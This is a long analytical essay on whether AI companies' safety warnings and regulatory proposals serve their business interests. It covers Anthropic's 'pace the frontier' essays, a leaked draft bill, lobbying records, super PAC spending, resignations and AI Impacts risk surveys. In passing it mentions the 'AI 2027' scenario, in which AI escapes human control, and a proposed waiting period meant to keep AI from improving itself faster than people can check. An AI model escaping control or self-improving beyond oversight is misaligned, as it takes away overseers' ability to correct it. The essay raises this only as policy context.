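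The first step treats two rivals as one company. Anthropic can safely lose ground to the firms behind it, but it is not clear that it can safely lose ground to OpenAI, and OpenAI has the same problem. Each might willingly slow down if it were sure the other would, but to be sure they would have to talk, and antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from talking about limiting output. Sacks sees this as a cartel, and the incentives are the same, since members of a cartel also hold back only if the others do. A safety pact could differ from a cartel in who sets the terms. If two companies decide in private when to start training again, the public has only their word for the reason. A published agreement that a regulator could end would be easier to trust, although it would need the sort of institution that Sacks calls a DMV.

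The American Conservative compares the waiver with a plan that Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. Swope wanted trade associations, limited to firms with at least 50 employees, to keep prices up. His plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, which let industries write their own codes of competition. The magazine portrays AI companies as needing a slowdown to stop losing money, which fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf does not oppose regulation and grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but he objects to letting the industry police itself.

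A slowdown can also benefit the leading company by keeping its rivals behind it. The most directly relevant proposal is in Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November. He suggested a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable frontier model to help build the next one, so that AI would not improve itself faster than people could check. By the direction test, this rule hurts the leader. If open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as an earlier Townhall column claimed, a laboratory behind the frontier could make up much of that distance during the wait. The leader could still sell its new model in the meantime, so it wouldn't lose income straight away, but it would lose some of its advantage.

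Competition from Chinese companies is also a problem for the cartel theory. An American law would not bind them, and Hot Air (2026) says their open models cost up to thirty times less than American ones. Swope's scheme could not have kept prices up if foreign manufacturers had been free to undercut it. The American Conservative answers that Amodei's proposed coordination with China would deal with that competition. But Sacks thinks China is "very unlikely" to join, and if he is right, a slowdown would give Anthropic's Chinese rivals a chance to catch up.

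### The bill that leaked

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft federal bill. A draft written for congressional staff is closer to what a company will settle for than its public essays are, so the leak was useful for checking each against the other.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge. No other agency could stop a model, and companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident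 reports. In June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", which left it room to accept some federal override in exchange for a strong law.

The loudest criticism came from people who want more regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced that summer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that the company feared enforcement against itself more than it valued enforcement against everyone. These critics were accusing Anthropic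 of ordinary lobbying for lenient treatment. A regulator this weak would be of little use to a company that wanted regulators to shut out its rivals.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also thought the draft was weaker on enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, but he called it "pretty reasonable" and said other leading companies had proposed less. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still limit the shutdown power for fear that a president would abuse it. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

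Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted, and that some members of Congress wouldn't pass safety rules unless the bill also limited some regulation. Mowshowitz quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and wasn't satisfied by it. Anthropic promised to revise the section on state laws.

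Sacks attacked the same draft from the other side. On 17 October he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But the draft counted any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, and he said this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he returned to the subject and put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the draft's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

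Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller training runs. Paperwork costing $500,000 adds half a percent to the cost of a $100 million run but 5 percent to a $10 million one, which was about the price of a run of 10^25 operations during the SB 1047 debate. California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller companies each year unless someone keeps raising it. Adding a revenue threshold, as California does, largely removes the problem.

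Amodei wrote in his second essay that burdening smaller companies "has never been our intent", because Anthropic's proposals applied "entirely or disproportionately" to frontier companies. Lawfare had also noted how often he says that rules should spare smaller companies. The 10^25 figure makes his claim hard to defend without relying on the word "disproportionately". Anthropic may have chosen the figure carelessly, perhaps by copying it from the EU, which uses the same one. Carelessness would be a much less likely explanation if the company kept the figure in a later draft after Sacks had pointed out its effect.

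The essay differed from the draft in more important ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted a government agency to set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching safeguards, whether or not the danger was imminent. He wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could add to. Companies would stay liable even if they complied, which answered Sacks's complaint that they wanted an approval process to replace product liability.

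The two documents are six weeks apart, with an election in between. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Anthropic may have limited its earlier request to what a Republican Congress would pass, then asked for what it wanted once Democrats had won. In June Amodei had written that the earlier transparency laws were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". A cynic would say the company asks each Congress for the mildest bill that will keep it respectable. The revised draft would help decide between these explanations, depending on whether its wording is closer to the essay or to the leak.

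### What four companies lobbied for

Researchers can use lobbying records to make a comparison like Stigler's before any rules exist. If safety laws mainly protected big AI companies, we would expect the biggest ones to want them.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal law overriding state AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, and preferred federal rules | Didn't support it, then said it could live with it | Asked the White House for relief from state laws in 2025 |
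| Google | Opposed | No public support | Lobbied for it |
| Meta | Opposed | No public support | Lobbied for it |
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Supported | Opposed the attempt in 2025, drafted a partial override in 2026 |

Google and Meta could afford compliance costs more easily than anyone, yet they fought the bills that would have imposed them. Meta had its open models to protect, but Google had no comparable reason. Evidently both companies expected regulation to cost them more than they would gain from any barrier it created for startups. Ng and LeCun, who was working for Meta at the time, had predicted the opposite.

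Anthropic could still gain from rules its big rivals oppose, as Philip Morris did in 2009. It was already publishing safety policies and testing its models, so SB 53 required little new from it and made its competitors do the same. On this theory the law would hurt OpenAI, Google and Meta, and would barely affect startups. But a cost of half a million dollars a year, or even fifty million, is too small to matter much to Google, so SB 53 must have given Anthropic only a tiny advantage. A reputation for responsibility is probably worth more to it, with customers and with the researchers it wants to hire.

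All four companies have an ordinary business interest in replacing fifty sets of state rules with one. Anthropic came closest to the others' position in the leaked draft, where it sought lighter enforcement and disappointed its allies in the safety movement. This is the best evidence so far that its lobbying can follow its business interests.

### Election money in 2026

The disagreement reached the midterm elections through two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend without limit but can't give to candidates. The totals come from a November report that NDTV Profit republished and, for some donors, from Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The Public First discussed here is unrelated to the polling firm of the same name.

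| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Donors named | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investor Ron Conway | Amodei and other AI safety advocates, with $20 million from Anthropic to an affiliated nonprofit |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
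| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores, author of New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores lost, although Public First had put nearly a quarter of its money into his race and outspent its opponents by almost two to one. It did better elsewhere, helping to elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its power, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. It also spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost in one of the year's biggest upsets.

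Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action, and newspapers assumed the money would fund campaign advertisements. Months later Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from political contributions. A spokesperson answered that Anthropic had restricted the money "from being used to influence federal elections". The nonprofit could spend it on educating the public about AI policy. The line between such education and campaigning is thin, since the group had run an advertisement that praised a New Jersey congressman and asked voters to phone him.

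Neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected the newspapers. Transformer thought the mistake probably helped the group, because politicians believed that a very rich company was backing it. This is a failure of candour like the Sierra Club's over gas money, but a smaller one, because the false impression exaggerated Anthropic's role. The restriction covered only the company's gift, and its founders could spend their own money. Transformer also feared that the group would be heavily outspent, but by its own count the group ended up spending more than its rival, Leading the Future. That rival had announced $140 million in commitments and reported spending less than half of it.

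Some of the missing money would have come from Brockman, who had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million. He withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, also withdrew in October.

Opposing donations from people at two leading AI companies rule out the idea that the whole industry is buying one policy, but they don't rule out capture by part of it. Oil and coal companies have often lobbied against each other, each wanting a law that suited it. OpenAI's chief executive endorsed a slowdown in September while the committee that its president, Brockman, had funded was still campaigning against strict rules. If OpenAI wanted regulation to protect its lead, Brockman was funding opposition to that goal.

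Money spent against regulation also achieves more than the same amount spent for it. A federal bill needs both houses, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so opponents need to block it at only one of these steps. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out the 60-vote rule after the election. The group spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose. By the control test, a super PAC has very little hold over a candidate who has already won. Both networks also spent far less than Musk, who put more than $445 million into the same elections.

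### Danger as advertising

The charge that warnings are advertising could be true even if no law passes. Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the security company Surfshark, called the talk of AI threatening humanity a "marketing move" in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. He thought it drew attention away from scams that AI already makes cheaper.

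The most detailed version of the accusation is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a programmer who has followed the warnings since 2019, when OpenAI called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. He argues that every warning from Anthropic in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. The first "pace the frontier" essay came ten days before the release of the model Claude Opus 5.5, and the second came eleven days after the company's shares began trading. He admits that he can't prove anyone planned this and says he doesn't need to.

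Anthropic has so many corporate events that publishing a warning close to one is weak evidence of a scheme. Between the two essays, it released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, filed its public share prospectus on 26 October, released two more models on 9 November and listed on 19 November. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 were within eleven days of one of those dates, so a warning published on a random day would have had an 86 percent chance of looking suspicious. Even if a scheming company would always have chosen such a day, the timing multiplies the odds of a scheme by only 1.16.

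The theory that AI companies' warnings serve as advertising is most plausible when the danger is a specific ability of the model. When Anthropic said in April that its model Mythos was too good at finding security flaws to release widely, it was also telling banks and governments that the model was very good at finding them. Warnings of extinction or mass unemployment make less sense as advertising, and by the autumn of 2026 they were hurting the companies. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, which AI companies need more of. The warnings were only one cause of that mood, along with electricity bills and a run of AI-enabled hacks.

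### Delays, and whether they cost anything

TechRadar observed in mid-September that none of the companies supporting a slowdown had named a model that would arrive later because of it. On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building one, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists two further steps. The company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and it was moving more than 100 employees from building capabilities to safety work. By the standard Sacks had set with "go ahead", this counted only partly in Anthropic's favour, because the company still asked for a law.

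Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. But Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it was delaying a new base model "for more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. So Anthropic didn't invent the delay for the essay. METR's evaluators were also working inside the company until the end of October and could be asked what they saw.

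A better objection is that the delay suited the company. In its prospectus, Anthropic explained the delay as protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Those weights are Anthropic's most valuable property, and any careful owner would guard them before a stock market listing. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise can't show what investors thought of the delay.

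An earlier delay is harder to explain this way. Amodei says that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If so, it gave up far more than six weeks of pretraining. Sacks argues here too that the company had a selfish reason, since releasing a model that could break into banks would have exposed it to ruinous legal claims. Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter rules than Anthropic does, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

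Sacks's argument supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. If slowing down is good business, a company could do it without being sincere. A company that refuses may disagree with Sacks about what is good business, so its refusal doesn't show that it wants regulatory capture. An act can also be both prudent and well meant, as most safety measures in other industries are. Outsiders can learn about a company's motives only from cases where safety and profit conflict.

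Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, and critics in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) complain that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states would build the technology first. That may be his honest judgement, but Anthropic's shareholders would also want him to hold that position.

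According to UA.News, Amodei said that Anthropic would extend its pretraining delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. An extension of several months while OpenAI kept training would be much harder to explain as commercial self-interest than the first six weeks of the delay.

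## Statements made before the money, and experts without ties

Scott Alexander thinks outsiders already have enough evidence to judge the companies' motives. In an October 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, he called every story of a corporate plot behind the warnings, including regulatory capture, "clearly false". He gave three reasons: experts outside the big companies are as worried as those inside, company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the plots would be "incredibly dumb". The first two reasons, a comparison test and a timing test, can also be applied to the sceptics, but Alexander applies them to the advocates and mentions the sceptics only in an aside about LeCun.

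Alexander has a stake in the answer. In 2025 he helped Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control. But he mostly relies on dated statements, which readers can look up without trusting him.

### Five early statements

| Who | When | What he said | His work then | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | October 2013 | Debated what to do about the danger of superintelligence | Postdoctoral researcher in biology | Cofounded Anthropic in 2021 |
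| Elon Musk | October 2014 | Called AI "our biggest existential threat" | Ran Tesla and SpaceX, had invested in AI startups | Cofounded OpenAI in 2015, founded xAI in 2023 |
| Sam Altman | February 2015 | Called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | Ran Y Combinator | Cofounded OpenAI that December |
| Andrew Ng | March 2015 | Compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars | Chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company | Started AI Fund in 2018 |
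| Yann LeCun | 2015 | Said that most people who feared a superintelligence would remove its own safeguards weren't AI researchers | Ran Facebook's AI laboratory | Founded his own AI company |

Amodei does best on the timing test. On 27 October 2013, before he had worked for a technology company and before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, he discussed strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had been warning about superintelligence for years. The transcript runs to 62 pages. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, also took part, so Amodei knew a future funder of AI safety before he needed funding. Although nobody was paying Amodei for his opinions, that social tie is a reason to expect the two men to share them.

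Amodei also wanted rival companies to cooperate at least nine years before his 2026 call for coordination. In July 2017, when he was an ordinary employee at OpenAI, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the company's safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped that they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, who later gave Leading the Future $25 million, kept asking how OpenAI would raise money and win. The parts of Amodei's programme that critics attack most, such as the antitrust waiver and the threshold of 10^25 operations, don't appear in the early record that Alexander quotes.

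Musk is a weaker example than Alexander suggests. Alexander writes that Musk spoke in 2014 "before he had any business ventures in AI", but Musk had already invested in two AI startups, DeepMind and Vicarious, and Tesla had announced its Autopilot driving system earlier that October. Musk said he had invested to keep an eye on the technology. His warning was still a strange way to promote those investments, since he also said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight.

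Altman asked for regulation ten months before he helped found OpenAI. He wrote that in an ideal world it "would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because a great deal would depend on who built the first superhuman AI. Andreessen and Ng would later accuse him of wanting this kind of policy, in which the government favours some developers over others. Early statements like this one can clear someone of inventing a fear, but they can also show how easily the fear becomes an argument for his own company. That June Altman said AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, a remark Alexander doesn't think was a joke.

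### Ng and LeCun in 2015

The timing test is less informative about the two sceptics, because both worked for large technology companies when they made their best-known early remarks. Ng had joined Baidu in 2014, after Google, and LeCun had joined Facebook in December 2013. Before that, as a professor, LeCun had complained that hype was dangerous to AI, but he was attacking a startup's boasts and wasn't discussing catastrophe.

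The early remarks rule out some motives. In 2015 no legislature was close to passing a law on advanced AI, so neither man could have been trying to stop one. Ng had not yet founded AI Fund or joined Amazon's board. His later claim that big companies spread fear to hold back open-source rivals can't explain his original doubts, since he voiced them before anyone had proposed licences. An employer in 2015 might still have preferred its chief scientist to sound reassuring, and scientists who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding had their own reasons to dislike wild predictions.

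Amodei worked for Ng at Baidu from late 2014 to late 2015, and he already thought superintelligence was a serious danger when Ng made the Mars remark. The two disagreed while working on the same technology for the same employer, so Baidu's interests can't explain both opinions.

Ng's remark was an argument as well as testimony. One reply, quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, is that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are already spending heavily on more capable AI. A closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. That objection was good in 2015 and has become stronger since, regardless of who paid Ng.

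### People who left

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Alexander counts him as an expert with no major AI company behind him, but that was true only after he left. He had worked at Google for ten years and came to think the danger was close while he was still there. Before that, he had expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people. He was 75 and probably gave up little except a salary, so his departure shows that he wanted to speak freely but is weak evidence of sacrifice.

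Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. He refused, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million. OpenAI dropped the threat within weeks, after journalists reported on it, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

Coxon's loss is the best documented. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he told reporters that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested and had nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that employees must stay six months before their shares vest. He still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before, but a slowdown in the industry would hurt that investment. The Next Web's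 *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he is leaving AI, so he isn't advertising himself to another laboratory.

A sacrifice like this makes it much easier to believe that the speaker is sincere, but it doesn't give the speaker any more knowledge. Coxon said he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but that he worried about where the industry was heading. His most useful testimony was that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private, which would be the reverse of what the tobacco companies did. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and kept his job, replied that "Jacob is correct here". His agreement supports the claim about staff, though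 he could hardly speak for every executive.

Most employees who worry about AI risk stay in their jobs. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. That belief is hard to check and convenient for a well-paid researcher to hold. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative.

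Sceptics rarely have the chance to show their sincerity by resigning. An AI researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated can say so and keep the job, and the employer will often be pleased. Someone who joined a safety team and gradually stopped worrying may move to another team without announcing it. A list of people who resigned in protest will therefore consist mostly of people worried about AI risk, whatever the balance of opinion inside the companies.

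The nearest case among sceptics is probably Timnit Gebru, who lost her post as co-head of Google's AI ethics team in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. She has since dismissed talk of extinction as a distraction from what companies are doing now. But her dispute with Google was about bias and environmental impact, and she wants more regulation. Her case is good evidence that someone can doubt predictions of catastrophe without serving the industry, but she didn't give up her job to say that AI is safe.

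Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often hostile to AI companies. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports her objection that predictions of extinction can't be disproved. The same article quotes Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, who thinks an AI-designed plague would probably fail because making a virus depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of steps. Xing is also president of a university in Abu Dhabi devoted to AI and has cofounded AI companies, so he is less of an outsider than his professorship suggests. A virologist with no such ties could assess his argument about viruses.

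### The AI Impacts survey

Individual cases can't show what most experts think, so Alexander relies on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group questioned researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents were about a tenth of those invited. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. Among the 1,489 people who answered the question about that risk, the median estimate was 10 percent and the mean was 18 percent, according to SMARTmania.

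Katja Grace, who runs the survey, explains its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the nearly identical 2023 round as her example. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 replied, or 15 percent. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents got $50. The team randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the extinction question, and the median answer to each version was 5 or 10 percent.

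Nine in ten researchers did not answer in 2024, and the frightened ones may have been more likely to reply. Selection of this kind can be very strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject, asked almost the same question before it started, gave a median answer of about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent for the original question in the 2023 survey.

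Grace checked for this in 2023 by looking separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who were unlikely to have answered out of concern. Their median was also 5 percent. Only about 10 percent of all respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs, so safety researchers probably made up no more than roughly that share.

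Suppose researchers who would put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more were twice as likely as everyone else to reply to the 2024 survey. The half of respondents who gave such an estimate would then correspond to a third of all the researchers invited. If they were three times as likely to reply, they would correspond to a quarter. The headline would change, but a quarter of the field would still be a great many people, which is enough for Alexander's argument if many of them have no company to promote.

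The rise in the median from 5 to 10 percent deserves less weight. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double when a small share of respondents move up. In 2023, 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, had already answered 10 percent or higher. The mean has risen only from about 16 to 18 percent. The response rate also fell.

It is less certain what the respondents meant than how many replied. The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and Grace concedes that simplifying the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI said on Washington State's public affairs channel that the median view was a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The figure is correct, but it was the median answer to the combined question.

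Small changes in a question's format can also change the answers a lot. Grace cites an earlier study in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". She replies that only one study has found this, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give numbers similar to or higher than the survey's. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued more broadly that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. Grace answers that people used to claim nobody in AI was worried, and that even unreliable guesses disprove this. She is right, and the survey is good evidence that the worry is common, though it is poor evidence that the chance of disaster is near 10 percent.

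AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Grace argues that paying researchers about $100,000 to reduce bias would be an odd way to please a funder who wanted biased results. The funder more likely influenced the choice of question, since an institute with other worries would have asked about something else.

### Industry and academia

The most useful figure for the comparison test comes from the 2023 round. AI Impacts looked at industry and academic researchers separately, and both groups gave median estimates of at least 5 percent. Academics should have been noticeably less worried if working for a company made people exaggerate the danger, and noticeably more worried if it made them play the danger down, as Yampolskiy argued. "At least 5 percent" is a crude measure and could hide a gap between 5 and 10, but it rules out one group being frightened while the other isn't.

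Most of the AI professors whom Abdalla and Abdalla could classify had taken company money at some point, so a professor with "no company affiliation", in Alexander's phrase, may still have financial ties to companies. But these ties don't easily support the theory that companies are paying for alarm. Google and Meta fund a lot of academic research and lobbied against SB 1047, so a professor who wanted to please them would be unlikely to answer that the chance of extinction was high.

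The survey also helps sceptics accused of selling their opinions. Nearly half of the respondents gave less than a 10 percent chance, and many of those were academics too. LeCun is unusually confident in his view, but calm AI researchers with no startup are easy to find.

Academics have non-financial reasons for caution. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended a meeting run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI that October, says the "AI winters", when the field lost its reputation by promising too much, taught researchers to prefer rigorous results to predictions. Academics are still a little more cautious about the future, but they now find it hard to name a task they are sure AI won't manage soon.

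Other surveys disagree about how prominent the fear is. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in industry, academia and government the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that existential threat wasn't their main concern. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4 percent, but even a perfect sample could have produced both results, because a researcher can think disinformation is the most pressing problem and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten.

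Some of this worry predates the present industry. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll conducted in 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. On average, respondents gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity, including an 18 percent chance of existential catastrophe. Highly cited AI researchers gave catastrophe only an 8 percent chance on average. Much of the sample came from conferences on the theory of AI and on human-level AI, which attract people who already take the idea seriously, and Bostrom was himself a leading source of the warnings.

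Two recent polls show how much depends on the word "catastrophe", though they don't help with affiliation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changes. The study's examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss above $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. The other poll is more relevant to policy. The news site Cybernews ran it among 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Almost 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred the current pace, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by nearly ten points. The poll also took place a month after Coxon's resignation, which was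 still in the news.

### Sincere people and self-serving rules

The early statements nearly refute the claim that company heads made up the danger to sell a product. Someone with that plan would have had no reason to spend a day in October 2013 arguing about superintelligence with Yudkowsky. The surveys similarly undermine the claim that the alarm comes from the companies, because researchers with nothing to sell share it.

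Regulatory capture doesn't require insincerity, though. Suppose Amodei was worried about AI risk in 2013. In 2026 he might propose whatever rules he thought safest, or he might prefer rules that also suited Anthropic. He would have said the same things in 2013 in either case, so the transcript isn't evidence for one over the other. Karpf can therefore accept all of Alexander's dates and still object to an industry policing itself.

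Alexander's evidence may even explain how capture could happen without a plot. Some of the people who feared superintelligence most decided that careful people should build it first, and investors with the same fear, such as Tallinn, funded them. The fear came before the companies because it helped create them. Once a company exists, its founder has a strong interest in continuing to believe the second half of the argument, that humanity is safer if his company stays ahead. The timing test should target that belief. Amodei's hope for cooperation is on record from 2017. His present view that a pause would be undesirable needs an equally early source before anyone can say that Anthropic did not influence it.

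The comparison test also needs to focus on the rules that companies have proposed, such as licensing or an antitrust waiver. Researchers without ties have told pollsters what they think of the danger, and a few have said whether they want a slowdown, but nobody seems to have asked a large sample of them about those rules. The closest evidence is the reaction to Anthropic's leaked draft bill, whose harshest critics included people who share the company's fear of catastrophe.

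## Documents obtained through subpoenas and disclosure rules

The tobacco case depended on papers that the companies had wanted to keep private and that courts forced them to hand over, whereas surveys and old transcripts record what people chose to say. Nobody has compelled records on that scale from AI companies. But a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI has opened some private files, and Anthropic had to disclose a good deal about itself to investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

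### OpenAI's suspicion

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the company, and he reportedly tried to bring Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg into the bid. OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of harassment. It also suspected that rivals were funding the advocacy groups that opposed its plan to restructure as a more ordinary company. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, complained in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". She wanted to know whether their backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors.

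From August 2025, OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). They included the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and The Midas Project. Encode, which had worked on SB 53, had three full-time employees. The Midas Project, which publishes criticism of AI companies, had one, its founder Tyler Johnston. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena for Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, to his home at dinner time.

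OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests to Encode, which Mowshowitz transcribes in *OpenAI #15*.

| Request | What OpenAI wanted | Tied to Musk, Meta or a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any part Musk had in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2, 3 | Dealings with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute over OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Documents on any gift, loan or investment from Musk | Yes |
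| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI | No |
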